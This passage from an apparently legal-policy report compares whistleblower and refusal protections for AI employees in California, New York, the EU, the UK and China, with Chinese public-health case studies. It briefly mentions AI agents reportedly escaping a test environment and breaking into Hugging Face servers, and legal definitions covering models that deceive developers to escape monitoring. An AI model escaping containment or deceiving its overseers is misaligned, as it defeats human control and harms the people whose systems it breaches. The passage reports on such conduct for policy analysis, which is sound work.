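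*Ein Ministerium windet sich*, a critical commentary from the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, quotes the defence ministry as arguing that the case had involved no genuine decision of conscience and that professional soldiers take on the risks of their occupation voluntarily. Courts have also been slow to use the constitutional right to freedom of conscience. Witschen, in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit*, found it surprising that a freedom with no express limits in the constitution was so rarely decisive in cases other than those about military service.

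### Orders that break the law

American employees have stronger legal protection when the task itself is illegal. The New Jersey judges drew on two Californian cases. In one, an oil company employee alleged that he had lost his job for refusing to join an illegal scheme to fix retail prices. In the other, a union employee had refused to give false answers to a legislative committee. The courts allowed both employees to sue. California's Labor Code now also forbids employers to retaliate against employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a law or regulation, whether or not they were in personal danger.

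The right to decline a task does not protect employees when the work is dangerous but lawful. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, counted 44 American states with some public-policy exception to at-will employment. But courts had asked employees to identify a specific breach of a statute, and in June 2025 no law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. Wilson and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where staff may refuse work that they reasonably believe would violate aviation regulations or standards. Mechanics can usually use that right when they doubt a repair, because there is usually a rule about it.

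Proposed reforms would not close this gap for refusal. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that legislators protect people who report any danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. They recommend protecting people who refuse an order only if the order would violate a law, rule or regulation. There is a reason for the difference, since a report leaves the decision to somebody else, while an employee who refuses acts on their own judgement. Under such a law, an engineer could safely report a dangerous but lawful project to the authorities, but the company could still dismiss them for declining to work on it.

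California has partly closed the gap in another way. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An order to skip a test promised in the framework could therefore be an order to break the law, which an engineer may refuse. But the company writes the framework, and if it promises little or revises the document before giving the order, the engineer has no such legal ground for refusing.

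### One engineer in California, Germany and China

Suppose a private company tells an engineer to start training a more powerful model. The engineer believes the company will not be able to control it and has explained why in a memo. The managers have read the memo and disagree. The training run breaks no law and puts nobody in the building in danger.

In California the company can dismiss the engineer the same day. OSHA's regulation does not apply, the Church Amendments do not cover privately funded work, and the order is not illegal. If the engineer sued, the company could call the dispute a difference of opinion between experts, much as Ortho did with Pierce's. The engineer's best chance is to find a promise in the company's published framework that the training run would break. Without one, refusing could be very expensive. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay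 for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer from abroad might also lose the right to stay in the country.

A German engineer could invoke conscience without having to prove that the model was dangerous. A court would ask whether the conflict was serious and genuine, and the memo would help to show that it was. Under the Munich ruling, the engineer would have a stronger case than the tram driver in two respects, because training the model contributes directly to the feared harm and would fill every working day. But someone who joins a frontier developer knows what the company makes, and so has accepted more of the conflict in advance. A company with other projects would probably have to offer a transfer, while one that only trains frontier models might lawfully dismiss the engineer with notice.

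A transfer protects the engineer, but colleagues can still train the model. The Munich ruling suggests that the protection would weaken as more of them objected. The judges thought one driver would be easy to accommodate, but ruled against him largely because many others might ask for the same. An AI company could argue that it can spare one engineer but not thirty. If a court agreed, German law would protect a single refusal more reliably than a mass refusal, even though the project can survive the first and might be stopped by the second.

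In China the right to refuse unsafe orders would not help, because the training run breaks no workplace safety rule. No conscience clause covers such work, and the constitution protects religious belief but not freedom of conscience in general. However, the Labour Contract Law does not allow employment at will, so a company can dismiss the engineer only on grounds listed in the statute. It would probably argue that refusing an assignment seriously breached its internal rules. The engineer could take the dispute to labour arbitration and then to court. If the dismissal was unlawful, the remedy is reinstatement or twice the normal severance pay. For an ordinary commercial product, the Chinese engineer may therefore have a better claim than the Californian one.

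But the claim is against the company, and it protects the engineer much less if the government wants the model. An arbitrator or judge who answers to the same authorities has little reason to side with the engineer, and severance pay does not help much if those authorities can also keep the engineer from getting another job. The Labour Contract Law lets the engineer resign on thirty days' written notice, but it does not protect against what officials might do afterwards.

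## Protection for reporting AI dangers in the United States and Europe

Legislators tend to protect employees who report a danger more readily than those who refuse to work on it, but only under certain conditions. The law has to cover the person reporting, the danger and the recipient of the report, and the person usually needs reasonable grounds for making it. There must also be a timely and adequate remedy if the employer retaliates. An insider whose case doesn't meet all these conditions may have no more protection than someone who leaked a trade secret.

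The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has protected particular groups, such as railway and food workers, but not yet AI staff. State laws protect some whistleblowers whom federal law does not. Most European countries have whistleblower laws that apply across industries.

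The table compares four laws and one bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has been proposed in the US Congress. SB 53 is California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and section 740 is New York's general whistleblower statute. All five protect employees who report what they reasonably believe, even if they turn out to be wrong.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Remedies for retaliation |
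|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with power to investigate | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| Labor Law section 740 (New York) | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Any breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
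| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, among others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer, authorities and, under conditions, the public | Set by each country, including interim relief |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | A danger to anyone's health or safety, a crime or a breach of a legal duty, among others | The employer, listed regulators and, under conditions, others | Compensation without an upper limit, sometimes reinstatement |
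| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US proposal) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state ways to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach in detail. Insiders are an obvious source of information for these checks, but the law specially protects only a few of them.

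Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include injury or death caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

The state had considered much broader protection. A task force convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, and an early version of the bill covered employees and contractors. Winshell, writing for the San Francisco Public Press, traces the narrower wording to bargaining with industry in the last weeks before the bill passed.

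Suppose two engineers at the same company see test results suggesting that a new model could escape its developer's control. One evaluates models for danger and the other makes training run faster. SB 53 protects the evaluator for reporting the danger, but probably not the training engineer, whose job doesn't include managing that risk. California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and under SB 53 a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety framework. The training engineer therefore has protection if the company has violated its framework, but little if the company has followed a framework that is too weak.

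The danger also has to be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at 100 people. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

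While the bill was still in draft, the Institute for Law & AI described a hypothetical company that keeps quiet after testing shows that its model gives excellent guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Under the final text, an employee who reported this could fall outside the danger clause even if they expected hundreds of deaths, because conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons.

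An employee may not know whether SB 53 applies to their company. The law covers frontier developers, defined as those that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and companies do not always publish how many they used. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers. It listed only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, a category that also requires annual revenue above $500 million.

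SB 53 has strong remedies for the employees it covers. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A court can temporarily halt the retaliation if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could matter more to a safety researcher than compensation years later, because a dismissed researcher loses access to the project at once.

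Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law as a whole but credits it for requiring this channel and for making companies tell employees their rights.

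The case for limiting insiders' disclosures is mainly a case for restricting who may receive them. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could obtain a company's methods by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone copy it. Neither risk explains why an engineer who reports to the attorney general in confidence should lose protection because of their job description.

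Since 2016, federal trade secret law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer without liability, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Reporting a danger that breaks no law may therefore expose a person to a lawsuit, even when a whistleblower statute protects their job.

### The danger standard in New York

New York's statute is much less specialised. Since January 2022 it has protected reports of any activity that an employee reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not the activity is illegal. It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't limit how the harm must happen. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they tell a public body, except in situations such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

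The same statute protects employees who refuse to take part in such an activity. An engineer in New York who declines a dangerous but lawful task therefore has an argument for legal protection that the engineer in California lacks. The New York engineer would still have to convince a court that the danger was specific enough, which may be difficult when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all.

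Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among US states, most of which protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois is another exception, since its whistleblower law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. But most employees who work on the riskiest models are in California.

### The European Union and the AI Act

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a far wider group than SB 53 does. It covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders and unpaid trainees, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. People may report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority. They may go public if they have reported to an authority and it has not acted adequately within the time limit, usually three months. They may also go public immediately if they reasonably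 believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

The Directive covers reports about breaches of EU law in particular fields, with exclusions for national security. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the Directive to breaches of that Act. Some reports about AI were already protected before then because they also concerned fields such as product safety or personal data.

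The Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, started in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Some rules for high-risk uses of AI start later still. These dates affect whistleblowers because a company cannot breach a duty before it takes effect.

The Directive has no general clause about danger, but the AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to public health and safety. An employee who thinks a company is releasing a dangerous model without adequate precautions can therefore often report the missing precautions as a breach. However, the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so a report about an alarming training run may fall outside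 it.

European employees can also prove retaliation more easily than employees in California. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. In California, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the harm.

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People outside Europe can use it too. But an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco would generally have to rely on American law to get the job back, even if the report concerned a breach of European rules.

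### The United Kingdom

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 already covers most dangers that an AI researcher might want to report. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, including actual or likely danger to anyone's health or safety. The Act is important for Google DeepMind, a frontier developer headquartered in London.

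Finding the right recipient is harder. Workers can tell their employer or a lawyer fairly freely. Outside the organisation, the simplest option is a regulator on an official list, but the worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's field. The list was built around existing bodies, such as those for workplace safety, finance and personal data, and a model that might escape human control fits none of their fields well. Telling a journalist is riskier because the worker must meet further conditions, including that the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances.

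An employer cannot contract out of the Act, since any agreement is void to the extent that it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. A dismissed employee has seven days to ask an employment tribunal for interim relief. If the claim looks likely to succeed, the tribunal can order that the employee's contract and pay continue until the full hearing. Few people who have just lost their job can find a lawyer and prepare such a claim in a week.

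### The proposed American federal law

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Senator Coons's office, 2025) lists co-sponsors from both parties and a companion bill in the House of Representatives. The senators complained mainly that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI employees from talking to the government, including Congress.

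The federal bill uses the same phrase as New York, "substantial and specific" danger, and adds national security to public health and safety. Federal law has protected government employees who report such dangers for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. They give the example of an employee who foresees that an AI model will break out of its test environment and attack another company. Under SB 53, that employee would need reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, whereas a substantial danger to the public would be enough under the federal bill.

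The bill would also stop companies from holding AI whistleblowers to arbitration agreements signed before a dispute arose. Many American employees agree when they are hired that a private arbitrator, rather than a court, will decide any dispute with the company. The proceedings are usually confidential, so colleagues and the public may never learn what the employee alleged. Whistleblowers would keep their other rights under the bill whatever they had signed.

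In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several gaps, the most awkward of which is in its definition of danger. The bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than reports of the danger alone. An employee might therefore have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the company could claim that almost any response was appropriate. No other federal whistleblower law uses this wording, so courts could take years to settle what it means.

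The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators, because they work through unpaid partnerships and are neither employees nor contractors of the company they want to report. Developers often let these independent organisations test a model before release, and the evaluators may discover that a company has reported only its favourable results. Nor does the bill cover breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53, reports to the public after other routes have failed, or refusals to carry out illegal orders.

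Double back pay may only replace lost earnings if much of a worker's pay is in equity. Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year, half of it in equity, and wins the case after a year out of work. If the court counted only the salary, double back pay would come to $500,000, the same amount the engineer would have earned that year. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also want it to cover retaliation through immigration status.

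In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. Both the amendment and the original bill were still proposals in late August.

### Silence agreements and the Right to Warn letter

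OpenAI's exit agreement showed how a company can discourage reports without punishing anyone for making one. To keep their vested equity, departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company. The promise covered even criticism based entirely on public facts, so it went well beyond protecting secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement in 2024, risking nearly $2 million.

After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and said it would remove them from future contracts. Lawyers for some current and former employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal financial regulator, arguing that the company's agreements broke the commission's rules. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the law that had allowed OpenAI to apply this pressure had not changed. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but few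 employees want to risk their savings on the outcome.

The Right to Warn letter, which VentureBeat printed in full in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, followed in June 2024. Its 13 signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked them to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels failed.

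According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". But the company ran the hotline itself, and the signatories wanted to be able to report concerns to people outside the company. SB 53 has since met part of their request by barring frontier developers from using contracts to block protected reports to the authorities, but it does not protect employees who go to the press.

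### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, to investigate. About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

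News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a four-page letter that the three published a week later. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest model to a news site or communicating improperly with METR. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said colleagues had become afraid to speak.

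Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said his managers accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, a programme manager, said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruitment work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

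OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's statement that all three fired researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including continued work with independent evaluators. OpenAI also said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say publicly what each person had done.

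*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece from people who help AI whistleblowers, presents the dismissals as proof that voluntary oversight fails. OpenAI had just promised to work with outside evaluators, and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing information with them. The criticism is fair if the researchers' account is correct, but if they repeatedly mishandled information, as OpenAI says, the timing may be a coincidence. The public evidence does not settle which account is correct, though OpenAI could reduce suspicion by giving the three researchers specific allegations they could answer.

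SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is true. The law protects reports made to an authority, a manager or a colleague, and METR is none of these. Wang would first have to show that her job made her a covered employee. The researchers would then have to show that they had also reported a catastrophic danger or a breach of the frontier AI rules to one of the recipients the law covers, and that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would have to produce clear and convincing evidence of its own reasons only after they had shown all this.

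### How these laws perform in court

The best-known international evidence comes from *Are Whistleblowing Laws Working?*, a 2021 study by the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that defends whistleblowers. It examined published rulings on retaliation in 37 countries with whistleblower laws. More than half of those countries had few or no published rulings, and where courts had ruled, whistleblowers lost most of the time.

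Published rulings are not a representative sample of disputes. An employer with a weak case has good reason to settle before a judge decides, so the cases that reach a ruling may be unusually difficult for whistleblowers. A lack of rulings may mean that a country's law deters retaliation. But it also gives employees little reason to rely on that law, and if they don't report dangers, there will be no retaliation cases to rule on.

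Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, partly to protect employees who report fraud against shareholders. Like SB 53 and the federal AI bill, the act requires employees to show only that their report contributed to their punishment. The law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years and found that whistleblowers won 3.6% of the initial cases and 6.5% of the appeals. He also found that officials often misapplied the burden of proof, and that judges dismissed many claims because the law did not cover the employee or the report.

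In 2010 Senators Chuck Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covers employees of listed companies' contractors.

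Even a strong claim can take longer to resolve than most people can wait. UBS, a Swiss bank, dismissed the analyst Trevor Murray in 2012 after he complained of pressure to slant his research. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that whistleblowers like Murray do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The appeals court then ordered a new trial on a different ground in February 2025, thirteen years after he lost his job.

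Most EU member states missed the December 2021 deadline to put the Whistleblower Directive into national law. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay and four other countries to pay smaller sums. Employees who reported during the delay often had to rely on older, weaker national rules.

SB 53 is too new to have a comparable record. Many early Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed in disputes over who the law covered, and SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves room for the same disputes. A company can begin its defense by arguing that managing risk was never part of the person's job.

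## Reporting dangers in China

China has some whistleblower protection, but it is underdeveloped, according to *Whistleblowing in China* (2022), a briefing for companies by the law firm Clifford Chance. Like the United States, China has no general law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. But according to World Law Group's *2024 WLG Whistleblower Guide* (2024), anyone who improperly discloses information about a whistleblower can be liable under China's civil code, criminal law and data protection law.

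The bigger difference is probably in which reports the state welcomes. China has schemes that reward people who help it supervise companies. Its regulators also respond more strongly to some public complaints than to private ones, so the common view that China punishes people who embarrass it or go public is too simple.

### Rewards for reporting a company

In September 2019, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines on regulating business. *国务院关于加强和规范事中事后监管的指导意见* (2019) moved officials from approving companies in advance to checking them once they were operating. Officials need to know what happens inside companies to do this, so the guidelines called for "whistleblower" and insider-reporting systems, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden dangers.

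This wording covers hidden dangers, so it is broader than most American whistleblower law, which protects only reports of a breach. But the guidelines address officials, and an employee can do little with them until a ministry or local government turns them into a rule. Several have, mostly for one field at a time. *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*, an overview by another law firm, Zhong Lun, describes the schemes for market regulation, securities and medicines. The work safety rate in the table comes from Hou's *Whistleblowers to get better rewards* (2020).

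| Field | What people may report | Reward | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work safety | Serious hazards and safety violations | 15% of the fine (2020 rate) | Shanxi province accepts them about mines, with contact details |
| Market regulation | Violations serious enough for closure, loss of a licence or prosecution | Up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) | Accepted |
| Drugs and medical devices | Serious quality and safety problems, reported by insiders | Yes, on similar conditions to market regulation | Not eligible for a reward |
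| Securities | Serious market misconduct | Up to 1 million yuan, under a 2025 proposal | Eligible under the proposal if the person gives a name on request |
| Science and AI ethics | Breaches of the ethics rules | None specified | No specific provision |

Some of these schemes are clearly meant for insiders. Shanxi Emergency Management Department's *山西省矿山安全生产举报奖励实施细则* (2026), the mine-safety rules of a major coal province, encourages reports from mine employees and from the parents, spouses and children of people killed. In market regulation, an employee who took part in the employer's violation may still qualify for a reward (DLA Piper, 2022). Under one scheme, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation pays 1% to 5% of the fine, and twice as much to insiders. If a company were fined 10 million yuan for an exceptionally serious violation, an insider who supplied full and direct evidence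 would receive the maximum reward of 1 million yuan.

The drug scheme comes closest to covering researchers. LexisNexis' *Three Departments to Reward Internal Whistleblowers on Quality and Safety of Drugs* (2025) lists organisations involved in research and development among those whose staff may report. But staff receive a reward only if investigators confirm the report, close the case and impose a penalty, so someone who correctly warns of a danger that involves no violation receives nothing.

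The government also encourages companies to pay staff who report hazards internally. Huanqiu's *应急管理部公布12个生产经营单位事故隐患内部报告奖励案例*, a list of official success stories, begins with an employee of a Liaoning food company who received 2,000 yuan for noticing a wild cat stuck on a transformer. Companies gathered more than 12 million internal hazard reports in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025年我国重特大事故为个位数* (2026). Managers have good reason to welcome reports like the one about the cat, so the total is poor evidence that employees would report a danger their managers wanted to hide.

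### Anonymity and remedies

Anonymity under these schemes protects people mainly from their employer. In Suzhou, a large industrial city, the Emergency Management Bureau's work-safety rules (*苏州市应急管理部门安全生产举报奖励*) forbid inspectors from showing the report or a copy of it when they visit a site. Hiding from the state is much harder because Chinese phone numbers and online accounts are tied to real names. Officials may also have to reveal a whistleblower's identity in some legal proceedings or where national security is at stake, according to the World Law Group guide.

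An employer that retaliates may face administrative or criminal penalties. The employee can seek the usual remedies for unlawful dismissal, which are reinstatement or double severance. Clifford Chance cites no case in which a whistleblower won either.

Compensation could be small relative to an AI engineer's salary. Normal severance is one month's pay for each year worked, and monthly pay above three times the local average doesn't count. An engineer unlawfully dismissed after three years would receive double that, or six months' pay subject to the same cap.

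### Ethics rules for science and AI

Since December 2023, Chinese institutions that do ethically risky research have had to submit it to an ethics review committee. Under the rules, as translated by CSET, an American research centre on technology and security, any person or organisation has the right to report a breach to the institution doing the research or to the authorities. The institution investigates first. If it or the person in charge is under suspicion, a higher authority takes over, which avoids the worst conflict of interest.

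China added rules specifically for AI in March 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments jointly issued *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), which applies to AI research and development that may endanger life, health or public order, among other things. Reviewers must consider whether users can control and intervene in the system, and whether there is an emergency plan. A project leader must report any change in the risks, and the review committee can then suspend or end the project.

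These rules apply earlier in the work than the EU's AI Act does. On paper, a Chinese engineer could report an alarming training run to a committee with the power to stop it. But the employer normally sets up that committee, which may not be as independent as the rules promise when a flagship model is at stake.

People who report dangers also have little protection. The 2026 rules require companies and authorities to keep channels open for reports of ethics violations, but they offer no reward, anonymity or specific protection against retaliation. The rules also combine physical dangers with political ones. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the draft version required reviewers to confirm that a technology would neither endanger human lives nor undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A report that a chatbot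 criticises the Party might therefore get a quicker response than a report that it deceives its developers.

### The State Secrets Law

A revised State Secrets Law took effect on 1 May 2024. Besides defence and diplomacy, it covers secrets in science, technology and economic development. The revision introduced "work secrets", matters that public bodies and other institutions handle in their work that are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. When it is unclear whether something is secret, the secrecy authorities decide, and they can do so after someone has disclosed it. The law has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

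A private company's internal test results are usually trade secrets rather than state secrets. They could become state secrets if the company works for the military or on a classified state project. An engineer on such a project could then break the law by sharing them even with a regulator who has no clearance. Telling a foreigner is riskier, because the criminal law separately punishes giving state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations, with penalties up to life imprisonment and, in the most serious cases, death.

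Under Chinese health regulations from 1996, an outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry or a body it authorised announced it. A doctor who warned the public before then risked prosecution, even if the warning was accurate.

### Jiang Yanyong and the SARS figures

On 3 April 2003 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, and that three people had died. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon at a military hospital in the city, knew this was false because colleagues at another military hospital had told him that their hospital alone was treating about 60 patients and that at least six had died.

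Jiang wrote to two Chinese-language television channels, one of them the state broadcaster. Neither used the story, but his letter reached foreign journalists, and *Time* magazine published his account on 8 April. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's official count from 37 cases to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. Large-scale quarantine and daily public reporting followed. Jiang helped bring about these changes by giving outsiders specific numbers they could check, though the World Health Organization was also pressing Beijing about its figures.

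Jiang's superiors told him to stop talking to journalists, but he remained free. The following year, after he wrote to China's leaders asking them to reassess the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the military held him for about seven weeks and then restricted his movements. The authorities punished him far more severely for this letter about a political taboo than for his SARS disclosure, even though the disclosure had badly embarrassed the government.

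### Li Wenliang's message to his classmates

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned a private chat group of former medical school classmates that a local hospital had seven cases of SARS linked to a seafood market. He soon corrected himself, saying the patients had a coronavirus whose exact type was still unknown. He asked the group not to spread the news, but screenshots circulated widely within hours.

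On 3 January 2020 the police made Li Wenliang sign a reprimand for spreading false statements and disturbing public order. He went back to work, caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February, aged 33. His death caused widespread public anger, and the central government sent investigators to Wuhan. In March the city's police withdrew the reprimand, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers. The government named him a martyr in April.

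Li's warning may have led some colleagues to protect themselves, but it did not change official policy in time. The authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Li's death had more political effect than his warning. But clearing him carried fairly little political risk for the central government, which could blame the local police. That September, Beijing adopted a regulation on public health emergencies that included protection for whistleblowers, as DataGuidance's *Beijing* notes. A doctor elsewhere who had seen what happened to Li would still have had good reason to keep quiet.

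### Zhang Yongzhen releases the genome

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received a sample from a Wuhan patient on 3 January 2020. The same day, the national health authorities forbade laboratories to publish anything about the disease without permission. By 5 January his team had sequenced the virus's genome. He warned the health authorities that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the air, but they didn't publish the genome.

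On 11 January Zhang's Australian-based colleague Edward Holmes telephoned him as he sat on a plane about to take off, and asked to release the genome. Zhang agreed, and Holmes posted it online within the hour. Scientists anywhere could now design tests and vaccines without a sample of the virus. The American company Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days later. Chinese government laboratories, some of which had sequenced the virus more than a week earlier, published their own results on 12 January. Zhang's release may have made the genome available only a day sooner, but it probably prompted the laboratories to publish, and without it the wait could have been much longer.

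Also on 12 January, the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". They never publicly called this punishment, but the timing strongly suggests it was. In 2024 he slept outside another laboratory after its managers evicted his team, citing renovations. They let him resume work there after the protest drew attention.

Jiang and Zhang both had more effect through a foreign outlet than through the Chinese bodies they had approached first. Each also supplied information that others could check or use at once and that nobody could withdraw after publication. Li, who went to neither the press nor the authorities, received the most explicit official rebuke for what he disclosed. All three had information that health officials were holding back, which seems to have mattered more than how widely they meant to share it. But these cases are famous, and few outsiders would know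 if an official had quietly acted on a doctor's warning or the police had suppressed one completely.

### Public complaints about polluting companies

The best evidence that public pressure can work in China comes from an experiment on pollution. The government monitors emissions from 24,620 major industrial plants and publishes the readings hourly. Regulators can therefore see which companies break the limits, but more than a third still did so at least once in 2019.

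Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly divided these companies into three groups. From May to December 2020, whenever a company broke an emissions limit, volunteers responded according to its group. They did nothing about a seventh of the companies. For another seventh, they posted a complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the local environmental regulator. For the rest, they complained privately, by messaging the regulator, using its website or hotline, or telephoning the company. The public and private complaints used much the same wording. The volunteers acted on nearly 3,000 violations.

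Public complaints reduced later violations by more than 60% compared with the companies left alone, while private ones reduced them by about 25%. The public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the companies' emissions by 12.2% and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%.

The researchers paid to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. This added publicity made regulators 40% more likely to reply and almost 65% more likely to inspect the site. Regulators did not appear to neglect other companies as a result. Air quality was slightly better in cities where more companies were open to complaints, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

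The complaints contained no new information about emissions for regulators, so they must have worked by showing that people were unhappy. Local regulators explained to the researchers that politicians who could affect their careers unofficially told them not to hurt production or jobs, but that everyone also knew a protest could end a career. Leniency was therefore safer for a regulator when there was no public discontent, but a visible complaint made it riskier.

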